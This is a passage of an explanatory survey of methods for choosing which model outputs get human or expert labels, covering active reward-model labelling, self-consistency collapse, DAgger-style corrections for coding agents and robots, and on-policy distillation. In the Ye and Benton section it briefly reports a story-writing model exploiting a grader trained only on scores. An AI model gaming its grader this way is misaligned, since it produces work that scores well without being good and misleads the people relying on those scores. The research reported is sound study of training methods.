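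ActPRM sends a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average prediction has less than 95% confidence in either direction or the standard deviation of their predictions exceeds 0.005. The reasoning model QwQ-32B labels these solutions, and the reward model trains only on them.

With half the labels, this method matched the score from labelling the whole pool of 100,000 solutions, which was 67.3% on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. It beat random selection of the same number of labels by 3.3 points, and with 62.5% of the labels it reached 68.0%. Most of the other thresholds tested also beat random selection. Using both conditions worked better than using either alone.

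The next experiment started with about 1.06 million solutions, of which the filter kept 563,030. To check whether the resulting model did well only because the pool was good, Duan and colleagues drew 256,000 solutions at random from the filtered set and 256,000 from the whole pool, and trained the same starting model on each. The filtered set gave consistently better results. It also raised the training loss by about 0.05, which the team takes as a sign that the examples were harder and more informative. Wrong labels would raise the loss too, and QwQ-32B scores only 81.6% on ProcessBench itself, but bad labels can't fully explain the higher loss because the test scores improved.

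Mathematics suits this kind of selection because a step in a calculation is usually either right or wrong. A prediction near 50% therefore tends to mean that the model hasn't learned to judge the step, rather than that people disagree about it, as they might on a question of taste.

ActPRM and the OpenAI method can treat the same solution in opposite ways. Suppose every head gives every step a probability of 0.98 of being correct, but the final answer is wrong. ActPRM discards the solution because the heads are confident in every step. The OpenAI method uses an answer key, so it puts the solution near the top of the list for labelling. ActPRM saves half of the labels, which is evidence for labelling where a model is unsure, but only indirect evidence for labelling where it fails.

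### Fresh answers and well-chosen pairs

The largest gains reported for a stand-in labeller come from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on simulated choices between pairs of answers. The simulator is a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both answers, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the gap between the scores into a probability of choosing each answer, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Like people, it sometimes picks the worse answer, but its mistakes depend only on the score gap, not on the length of the answers.

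The team compared four algorithms:

1. Offline RLHF collects all of its choices on answers from the starting model, then fits a reward model and trains the language model once.
2. Periodic RLHF stops after every 400 batches of 64 choices, trains a new language model on everything collected so far and uses that model to write the next answers.
3. Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. The current model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them picked at random.
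4. Information-directed exploration does the same, except that it chooses which two of the sixteen to compare.

To make that choice, the algorithm uses an ensemble of 100 extra heads on the reward model. Each head predicts how likely the simulator is to prefer one answer to another, and the algorithm picks the pair on which these predictions vary most. Like the mutual-information criterion, this avoids pairs that are uncertain only because the simulator is about equally likely to prefer either answer.

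Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction comes from fresh on-policy data, since offline RLHF learns only from the starting model's answers. Another part comes from a small positive number that the team adds to every reinforcement signal in its online algorithms, without which performance eventually collapsed. Information-directed exploration also did clearly better than online RLHF, and only the difference between those two reflects the choice of pairs.

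Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold gain and, more speculatively, project a 1,000-fold gain, at which a million choices would achieve the same win rate as a billion choices used offline. They fitted the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to the win rates, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants for each algorithm. The experiments used 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its data. It also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. If either levels off first, the gain could be very different.

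In one of the paper's examples of the variance rule, a prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between them wastes a label. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.". Two answers drawn at random from sixteen will often be near-duplicates, so some of the rule's benefit probably comes from avoiding them.

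The algorithm doesn't look for failures. It requests one label for every prompt, easy or hard, without any prior check on whether either answer is bad, so both may be excellent. The team leaves the choice of prompts to future work. A developer who wanted to concentrate labels on the questions a model gets wrong would have to start with that choice.

Choosing each batch based on the last also requires labellers who answer promptly, and many annotation projects instead prepare one large batch in advance. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) studies that case. The method generates many answers per prompt, since answers are easy to produce, and chooses all the pairs before any labelling begins. It favours pairs that together give precise estimates of the model features that most affect performance after DPO. Upper and lower bounds proved in the paper show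 that this criterion governs how close the trained model can get to the best one. The method also beat common selection rules on film reviews and on a standard set of assistant conversations. A team can therefore benefit from selecting pairs carefully even when it has no feedback yet on where its model fails.

### Clear winners or close calls

The pairs of answers that a reward model is most uncertain about are the most informative for training it, but they aren't necessarily the best for training a language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. For each prompt, 30 openly available models of very different abilities wrote answers. An ensemble reward model estimated each answer's quality and its own uncertainty, a selection rule picked two answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The team then used the finished dataset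 to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

Their two new rules are designed to select pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws two plausible sets of scores from the ensemble, then pairs the best answer under one set with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB selects the pair in which one answer could most plausibly beat the other by a wide margin. InfoMax, an older rule, selects the pair with the most uncertain outcome. DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and it assumes that the larger model's answer is better instead of using a judge.

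The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The first column of results shows the average across four tests of the language model, and the second shows the result on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Selection rule | Language model after DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DRTS (large gap) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
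| DeltaUCB (large gap) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| DeltaQwen (fixed pair, no labels) | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The language model did worse when trained on uncertain pairs than on random ones, and far better when trained on pairs with a large gap. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of the large-gap pairs beat models trained on 60,000 random ones. Much of the lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model judges the answers, but on the other three tests the average gain was still 8.3 points for DRTS and 6.7 for DeltaUCB, compared with 3.6 for random pairs.

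For the reward model, InfoMax beat random selection by 1.9 points, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The large-gap rules still led, though by less, and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset. The team suggests that variety matters more than contrast for this task.

The results in the first column seem to contradict the argument that a predictable comparison carries little information. Part of the explanation is that DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, however obvious the winner is to a separate reward model. The language model also learns from the text of both answers, not just the verdict. Pairing a poor answer with a good one works somewhat like a correction, because the model can imitate the good answer. When both answers are strong, the model has little to learn from the difference between them, and the judge is more likely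 to pick the wrong one.

DeltaQwen takes this furthest. It had the best language-model result in the table without any labels, so for training a language model, the contrast between the answers was what mattered and the verdict added little. The same data trained a poor reward model, and DeltaQwen lost much of its advantage when the team replaced DPO with two related methods. Even so, paying a person to confirm that a bad answer is worse than a good one looks like poor value when a cheap rule can predict the verdict. The experiment is weaker evidence about a model's own failures, because the rejected answers came from a pool of 30 models and many of their mistakes may have been ones the model in training would never make.

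### When a model outvotes the truth

Some developers train models on mathematical questions without an answer key. The model attempts each question several times, its most common answer is treated as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that agree with it. This works while the most common answer is usually right. When it is wrong, training makes it more common still, and so more likely to be treated as correct the next time. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that models trained this way improved at first and then collapsed. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the questions whose most common answer was wrong.

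They then asked which questions most need a true answer. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, answering 12 five times and 15, the correct answer, three times. GRPO, the group-based algorithm they used, rescales the rewards within each group. If the majority vote sets the rewards, each 12 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each 15 gets −1.29. Using the true answer instead flips the signs. The team measures the harm as the distance between the two lists of advantages and calls it the Corrective Advantage Gap. Here it is 5.66, the largest possible value for eight attempts.

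If the other three attempts are also wrong, the gap is only 2.83. The true answer then stops training from rewarding 12, but there is no correct attempt to reinforce. If the majority is right, the gap is zero and the label changes nothing. A label is therefore most useful on a question the model usually gets wrong but gets right at least once.

This differs sharply from choosing the questions on which the model is most divided. If seven attempts agree on a wrong answer and one is right, the gap is again 5.66, because rescaling gives the lone correct attempt a large advantage. But the entropy of a seven-to-one vote is only 0.54 bits, against 0.95 for five to three, so selection by entropy would rank this confident error much lower, although correcting it matters just as much by the team's measure.

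Nobody can calculate the gap without the label, so the team's method, CARE, predicts it. A small classifier first estimates whether the majority answer is right, using signals such as the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal state. CARE trains the model on the majority answers that seem most reliable, at reduced weight. A second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining questions, and CARE requests labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest.

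The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematical problems for three model sizes. Each method in the middle four rows used the dataset's answer key for 20% of the questions. The perfect-foresight row uses the real gap, which a developer wouldn't have.

| Which questions got true answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
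| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Most divided votes | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Largest gap, with perfect foresight | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

On the largest model, CARE came within a point of full labelling with a fifth of the labels. CARE also discards majority answers it rates as unreliable, while the random, divided-vote and perfect-foresight methods train on all of them. This is how CARE can beat a method with perfect foresight. When Wang and colleagues removed the unlabelled questions from the other methods' training data, all of those methods improved, so part of CARE's lead comes from discarding bad majority answers rather than from choosing better questions to label.

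The fairest test of selection compares random choice with perfect foresight, because those two methods treat the unlabelled questions the same way. Perfect foresight gained about 4 points over random choice on the largest model and 2.8 on the middle one, but nothing on the smallest. Choosing by divided votes gained 1.4 points over random choice on the largest model and lost slightly on the other two. In this experiment, labelling harmful failures helped more than labelling uncertain cases, provided that some method could distinguish the two. In a separate test, CARE did worse when a random choice replaced its second classifier, which also suggests that the choice of labels matters.

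### Where random selection did as well

Other experiments found little or no benefit from choosing which pairs to label. Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with an uncertainty-based rule in on-policy DPO. The rule picks prompts on which the model's answers have high entropy, then takes the pairs from those prompts with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The team tested four language models of up to seven billion parameters, using several judges that ranged from a weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5.

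Choosing pairs with the selection rule rarely worked meaningfully better than choosing them at random. When a strong reward model judged harmlessness, the trained version of Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting point 61.5% of the time with selected pairs and 60.9% with random ones. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, those figures were 66.4% and 85.1%. Selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra computation seems harder to justify with a cheap automatic judge than with people, whose time might cost more than the computation.

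The rule did help prevent collapse. In some runs of Gemma-2B on random pairs, general ability fell steeply, and scores on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with the safety reward model and 12.4 with the weak one. With pairs selected by the rule, general ability stayed roughly level. The more capable models were less prone to collapse and gained less from the rule.

This rule prefers large gaps, as DRTS and DeltaUCB do, but it performed poorly, probably in part because its answers all came from a single model. Melikidze and colleagues drew answers from 30 models, which guarantees some very good and very bad ones. Answers from one model are much more alike, so even the widest gap may be narrow. The implicit reward is also a weaker guide than a separate ensemble, particularly early in training, when it is close to zero for every answer. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current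 model's answers are already so relevant that training on a random sample works nearly as well. They tested only one selection rule, so their result is stronger evidence against that rule than against selection in general.

A second negative result is harder to dismiss because the study tested a rule that targets the reward model's actual mistakes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied two tasks that no program can mark. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert wrote a long critique of each piece of work and scored it out of 100.

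Training directly on the expert's scores used on the order of 100,000 scores and raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. To get the same improvement from fewer scores, Ye and Benton then trained a weaker grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and trained the writer against that grader. Every few hundred steps, they collected new critiques of the writer's latest work from the expert and updated the grader. The story writer achieved the full improvement with a third of the expert samples and about 80% of it with a twentieth. The research planner achieved the full improvement with a tenth.

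Those savings are relative to having the expert score everything, and don't come from choosing which outputs the expert sees. The critiques mattered a great deal. When the grader learned from the same volume of data but only from the numerical scores, the story writer began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. Fresh feedback also mattered. When the team restarted the story writer from scratch with graders from different rounds, it made the full improvement with the second and third graders but not with the first, which had seen only the original model's stories. The later graders had also learned from more critiques, which may explain part of the difference.

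The team compared three ways to choose the outputs that go into a grader's instructions. The first was random choice. For the second, the team graded each output ten times and took those with the most variable grades relative to their average. For the third, it took the outputs on which the grader and the expert disagreed most about how a piece compared with others on the same prompt. The third method finds known failures of the reward model, but it saves no expert time because the expert has to score the whole pool first. Neither the second nor the third method made the grader agree with the expert any better than random choice did, either at the start of training or after the writer had learned to exploit the first grader.

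The test's design limited how much selecting examples could help. The graders learned from instructions rather than fine-tuning, and instructions can use only five to ten full critiques. The team chose these from a pool of about 100. A few examples can convey what the expert generally values, and typical outputs may do that as well as the most contentious ones. Noise could also easily have hidden a modest benefit, because two sets of instructions written from the same examples differed more in quality than the selection rules differed in their average results.

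Each rule also had its own weakness. Variable grades show where the grader is unsure, but a grader that consistently overrates clichés gives steady grades, so this rule misses the error. Picking the largest disagreements with the expert catches that error but also picks up flukes. The expert's score for a single story varied by 4 or 5 points between readings, so this rule favours stories that the expert happened to score unusually harshly or generously.

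Ye and Benton also measured success in this test by how closely the grader's scores tracked the expert's, and did not train a writer against each version of the grader. Closer agreement with the expert usually goes with a better writer, but in some of their other runs the writer got worse even while the grader and the expert still broadly agreed. Their fine-tuned graders, which produced the large savings, were trained on 1,500 to 10,000 new critiques in each round. With that many critiques, a selection rule could cover many kinds of mistake at once, but the team tested selection only in a setting limited to five to ten examples.

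## Multi-step tasks: correcting the model from where it went wrong

An AI agent fixing a software bug may take 30 or more turns, searching files, editing code and running tests. Each action changes what it sees next. If it opens the wrong file on turn 3, it has to choose its next action with that file in its context. One early error can lead to a long series of situations that a competent programmer would never have got into.

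### What expert demonstrations leave out

Developers often train agents by imitation. An expert does the task from start to finish, and the model learns to predict each of the expert's actions. But an expert rarely makes the model's mistakes, so the data contain few examples of how to recover from them. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found that only 3.68% of the sampled episodes included a recovery from an error.

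Covariate shift is the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the model meets when it acts on its own. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured it in two software agents trained to imitate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They turned the history of each attempt into a list of numbers and compared the agents' histories with Claude's, turn by turn. The gap shrank slightly until about turn 10, grew sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

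More demonstrations do not necessarily make a model better at a multi-step task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an experiment in which a person steered a kart round a floating track in a racing game and a simple model was trained to copy the steering. Training on more of the person's laps did not reduce how often the model fell off, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

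### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), has the expert label the situations that the model gets itself into:

1. The expert does the task, and the developers train a first model to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The model attempts the task itself.
3. For every situation the model reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new model on the whole set.
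5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that does best in testing.

Step 3 produces a correction for every action the model took, including the good ones, so DAgger doesn't target failures. The data still includes failures because the model's errors determine which situations it ends up in.

In the kart game, each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 images labelled by a human. After five rounds the model almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. A model trained on the same number of human-labelled images from ordinary demonstrations did not improve. The comparison used only one track and a very simple model.

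The benefit depends on how much a model's earlier actions affect its later inputs. In a handwriting test, where the model's guess at the previous letter was the only input its actions affected, DAgger raised accuracy just from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### What the bounds promise

Suppose a task has T steps and the model picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Ross and colleagues show that under pure imitation, the number of extra bad steps can be as high as the order of T²ε. With DAgger it is at most about uTε, where u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a 1% error rate over 50 steps, T²ε is 25, while uTε is 0.5 if u is 1.

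Errors grow with the square of the task's length when the model can't recover from its mistakes. If a model with a 1% error rate gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it gets about 11 of 50 steps wrong on average. Over 10 steps it would get only about 0.5 wrong, so a task five times as long leads to about 20 times as many wrong steps.

The term uTε comes from a thought experiment in which the expert starts out doing all 50 steps, then hands them to the model one at a time, starting with the first. Each handover adds at most u times the chance that the model picks a different action from the expert's at that step, so T handovers add at most uTε.

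The improvement therefore requires mistakes to be recoverable. If the expert needs five extra steps to undo an error, u is 5 and the bound is 2.5. But if an error can't be undone, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, u can be as large as T. The bound is then 25 again, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of pure imitation.

The two bounds also define ε over different situations. For imitation, ε is the error rate in the expert's situations, while for DAgger it is the error rate in the situations that the successive models reached, which can be harder. A model with a 1% error rate on the expert's path and 5% on its own would have a DAgger bound of 2.5 even if u were 1.

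### Software agents with a stronger model as the expert

Two recent studies adapted DAgger to agents that fix bugs. Both used a stronger model as the expert, and their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check each fix.

Lauffer and colleagues had the student start each task and the expert take over at a random point in the first 30 turns and finish it. They call the result an on-policy expert correction. They kept only the attempts whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, then the expert found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

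The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had already learned from 2,000 Claude demonstrations and solved 31.2% of the issues. The team compared further training on corrections with further training on full demonstrations, both from Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Further training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| 2,000 demonstrations | 34.4% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
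| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |

With nearly equal totals, replacing some demonstrations with corrections gained 4.6 points in the first pair and 4 in the second. The totals count whole attempts, but training ignored the student's part of each corrected attempt, so the number of expert-written steps may have differed. The gains are also only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference between two independent results on a 500-issue test, which makes them suggestive but not conclusive. Corrections also beat demonstrations for a 7-billion-parameter student. The mixture worked better than either alone, probably because a model also needs to see how a good attempt begins.

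*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm. At every turn, a random draw decided whether the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The student learned from the teacher's preferred action at each turn, whichever model had acted. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the teacher had 30 billion, and the training set had 2,338 tasks.

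The table shows the share of issues each student solved, out of the 466 that the team could run. In the single-handover method, the student starts the attempt and the teacher finishes it, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' study. In on-policy distillation, the student makes the whole attempt and the teacher grades it.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
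| Full teacher demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single handover | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These methods had the same budget for collecting attempts and updating the student. Reinforcement learning with GRPO did much worse, at 11.6% and 8.2%, but it used only 293 tasks, so the comparison is not equal. On a separate set of 100 tasks, turn-by-turn mixing beat distillation by one task with the smaller student and three with the larger. The margins are small, but turn-by-turn mixing was ahead in every comparison.

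The student's own attempts also caused problems early in training. With about 3,000 training samples, models trained with turn-by-turn mixing solved 20% of a 100-issue subset, while those trained with on-policy distillation solved 13%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to weak students getting stuck immediately, which leaves the teacher commenting on hopeless attempts. Training on full demonstrations stalled later, with scores peaking at 20% and slipping to 19% with more data, while turn-by-turn mixing reached 26%.

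Both studies picked the takeover points at random, so their results support correcting a model in situations it reaches on its own, but they don't show that an expert should wait for a failure before taking over.

### A grade on every token

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to single tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a language model writes. The student writes a whole answer, and for each token the teacher reports how likely it would have been to write the same one at that point. The token's grade is

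log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

where both probabilities depend on everything the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the grade is −3.9. If they agree, it is zero. Training makes tokens with low grades less probable. Averaged over the student's own writing, the negative of this grade is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, known as reverse KL.

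*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a student model that is asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The student treats the question as arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher model gives its lowest grades to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the earlier reasoning. Labeling each step of a mathematical solution also locates errors, but less precisely.

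Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from 400,000 demonstrations and scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student model's own answers, raised this to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that ordinary imitation would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing, but this relies on extending a trend line well beyond the data. The demonstrations and the grades also came from different teacher models, so the saving may not come entirely from grading the student's own answers.

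People can't give this kind of feedback directly. A reviewer can point out the sentence where an argument goes wrong, but can't assign a probability to each word.

### When copying the expert is enough

The T²ε bound describes the worst case for a given error rate. A later proof by Foster and colleagues shows that imitation can avoid this if the student can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and is trained to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. The number of demonstrations it needs then does not explicitly depend on the length of the task. Long demonstrations give the student an action to match at every step, so a student that fits enough of them is unlikely to leave the expert's path. Asking the expert what to do in situations the student reaches gives no further advantage in the worst case.

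Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this on a number puzzle and two sets of mathematical problems. They created each expert by applying reinforcement learning to a small model, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, to imitate it. The student could represent the expert because they had the same architecture. Students trained on fixed answers from the expert matched it, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations came from a source the student could not reproduce, such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, imitation fell well short of the expert.

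A strong expert may hardly ever write the kind of answer that a weak student could learn, so a student limited to simple methods gains little from watching an advanced one. It can still learn from the expert's judgment of its own simple attempts. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a one-step task, where errors can't build up. Their guarantee for learning from the student's own attempts requires the expert's preferences to match the true goal, or to differ from it only in ways the student couldn't copy anyway.

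These experiments involved written solutions, not agents whose actions change files or move objects, so they don't rule out compounding errors in longer tasks. But they suggest that a developer with a closely matched expert should try plain demonstrations first.

### Experts who make mistakes

Correcting the student on its own path also has an advantage when the expert is noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who usually takes the right action but takes a random one with probability η. The student has to do as well as the expert would without the random actions.

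Suppose η is 10% and a slip ruins the rest of a demonstration. Then only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of 50-step demonstrations are correct throughout, so the student rarely gets a correct example of the last steps. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with task length, in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps. With η at 10%, this factor is about 240 for 50 steps and 46,000 for 100.

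If the expert instead comments on the student's own attempt, each piece of advice has a 90% chance of being right, however many mistakes came earlier. The student takes its own actions, so one piece of bad advice doesn't ruin the attempt, and the mistakes average out over many rounds. The number of rounds the paper's general algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of steps, so going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies it by four instead of nearly 200.

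That algorithm requires knowing how often and in what way the expert slips. A second one doesn't require this, but it works only if each situation has a single right action, the noise is not too strong and no particular mistake is too common. Human errors don't always meet these conditions. For example, if a reviewer misunderstands a rule in the same way every time, averaging won't remove the error.

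In one of the paper's experiments, the student added 31 numbers step by step, and the expert had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, after which everything it wrote was noise. After more than a million interactions, the student had learned nothing from either imitation or standard on-policy distillation. It reached perfect accuracy with a variant of distillation in which it always wrote its most probable next token instead of sampling one at random. When the expert made no such errors, the student learned fastest by plain imitation.

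People who correct models probably present both difficulties, since they make slips and often know or perceive things that the model can't represent. The theory therefore more strongly supports correcting a model's own attempts when the expert is a person than when the expert is a model that makes fewer slips and closely matches the one being trained. That support is still indirect, because Zhang and colleagues' version of online learning requires the expert's exact probability for each answer.

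### A better teacher can still make the student worse

Developers can use an error log, a written critique or a corrected solution for self-distillation. They show this feedback to a copy of the model, which serves as the teacher. They then train the original model, which doesn't see the feedback, to write what the teacher would write.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can lower the student's performance even when the teacher is better. Suppose there are three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0:

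| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 80% | 15% | 0.45 |
| Teacher | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.605 |
| Student after a small reverse-KL step | 9% | 69% | 22% | 0.43 |

The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so training makes the student less likely to give it. Most of the probability taken from that answer goes to the bad answer, which the student was already more likely to give than the excellent one. In this example, a student trained until it matched the teacher perfectly would reach 0.605, but developers often stop training early, and a limited model may never match its teacher.

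The paper's alternative, DistIL, makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers, weighting each by how often the teacher gives it. This objective is called forward cross-entropy. A small enough step of the idealised update moves the student's probabilities in a straight line towards the teacher's. A tenth of the way along, the average in the example would be 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.605, or about 0.47. Any teacher that is better on average therefore improves the student. The method needs only samples of what the teacher would do in the student's situations, not the teacher's probabilities, so a person could be the teacher.

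Agrawal and colleagues also criticise methods that grade each token without considering its effect on later ones. If an early choice looks harmless but leads the student to a point where its predictions differ from the teacher's, training should penalise the early choice. In a two-step example, training that ignores these later effects settles on an average reward of 1/3, while training that counts them reaches 2/5. Thinking Machines used the simpler version and reports that accounting for future tokens didn't help in practice, so the proven weakness may be uncommon. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on science, coding and mathematics, DistIL generally beat self-distillation with reverse KL and was more stable in long runs.

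### People who take over from a robot

Robot learning offers the closest equivalent to a person correcting an agent partway through a task. Hu and colleagues had operators watch two-armed robots hang up a shirt, seal a container and pack a takeaway box. When a robot seemed about to fail, the operator took control with a virtual-reality handset, moved it back to a familiar position, then completed the current stage of the task. The episode ended there, because any later situation would have resulted from a mixture of human and robot actions, and the robot would not encounter such situations when working on its own. After each round, the team retrained the robot on all the data collected so far.

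In the shirt task, this method was at least twice as data-efficient as recording full demonstrations. It also beat HG-DAgger, an earlier method in which the operator continues the task from where the robot went wrong. HG-DAgger in turn beat full demonstrations for the same amount of human data. This is direct evidence that a robot can learn more from human effort concentrated on its failures than from the same effort spread over whole tasks. But the team ran the full-demonstration comparison on only one of the real tasks, and the robot's unaided successes were added to the training data without being counted as human data.

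The final shirt-hanging robot succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier project had reached 75% with about 89 hours, but it used different robots and a different setup. Much of the gain came from retrying. If a robot completes a stage 60% of the time and can return to the start of the stage after a failure, three attempts raise its chance to about 94%. Returning is often easier to learn than completing the stage, since a shirt can lie on a table in many acceptable positions but has to fit the hanger in one.

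*AutoIntervene* (2026) also found that targeted takeovers beat additional full demonstrations on average across seven robot tasks. Its best version, in which software decided when to return control to the robot, used about 74% less recorded control time than the full demonstrations. Human operators sometimes kept control too long and recorded steps the robot could already do.

As the robot improves, it produces fewer failures to correct. In one task in *Recova* (2026), operators took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Someone still has to watch the successful episodes, just as reviewers of software agents have to read long transcripts to find the few steps that need correcting.

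### Leaving out the faulty steps

A corrected attempt contains the mistake as well as the recovery, and a model that imitates the whole attempt learns both. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter student on its own steps as well as the expert's, it scored 31.8%, almost the same as before training, compared with 40% when it trained on the expert's steps alone. For the 7-billion-parameter student, including its own steps made no difference.

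Keeping only successful attempts does not solve this, because an agent can waste 29 turns and still end up with working code. So Lauffer and colleagues also removed attempts with obvious loops, such as the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This filter removed only 3.6% of the larger student's attempts, all of which had passed the tests, but leaving them in lowered performance by 3.6 points. For the smaller student, the filter removed 8.5% of attempts, and leaving them in lowered performance by 6 points.

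Hu and colleagues followed a similar rule with robots. They trained on the human part of each corrected episode and used the robot's own actions only when it had finished the whole task unaided. The faulty steps still matter as context because they create the situation the expert has to recover from, but training the model to copy them is risky.

### When the expert should step in

If the expert takes over too early, the student has not yet reached the situations it needs help with. Lauffer and colleagues compared takeovers in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30, with 372 corrections and 372 full demonstrations in each set. Students trained on these sets solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the issues, respectively. The higher scores for later takeovers fit the finding that the student's path diverges most after turn 10, but the largest difference is only eight issues out of 500. Li and colleagues found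 that spreading the teacher's turns throughout the attempt beat any single handover by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested having human operators take over from a robot before it made an error. An operator wearing a headset saw the robot's next movements drawn in the air and took over if they looked wrong. For comparison, operators without the preview took over when they saw an error or thought one was likely.

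The team trained robots on these corrections in two ways. The first trained the robot to imitate the operator. The second also used the movements the robot had planned but not carried out. It used a logistic formula much like DPO's to train the robot to prefer the operator's action to its own rejected plan. The table shows success rates averaged over four tasks, with five correction episodes per task and 25 trials of each trained robot.

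| Takeovers | Imitate the correction | Prefer it to the rejected plan |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three episodes without, two with | 52% | 12% |

With plain imitation, earlier takeovers made little difference on average and lowered success in one task. They helped much more when training also used the rejected plan, perhaps because the two plans then show a good and a bad way to continue while the task is still going well. After a late takeover, the preferred action often just recovers from earlier mistakes.

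Robots trained on late corrections also made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, about ten times as often as robots trained on early corrections. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that robots benefited from learning to recover, because a robot needs both the skill and a sense of when to use it. The imitation column supports this, since a mixture of early and late takeovers did best there. But the same mixture almost ruined preference training, so a team deciding when people should step in also has to consider how the model will learn from their corrections.

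Operators may not follow the schedule. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions in robot tasks and found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, and that their corrections are often not the best available. An agent that moves quickly in the wrong direction may therefore get less help than one that pauses.

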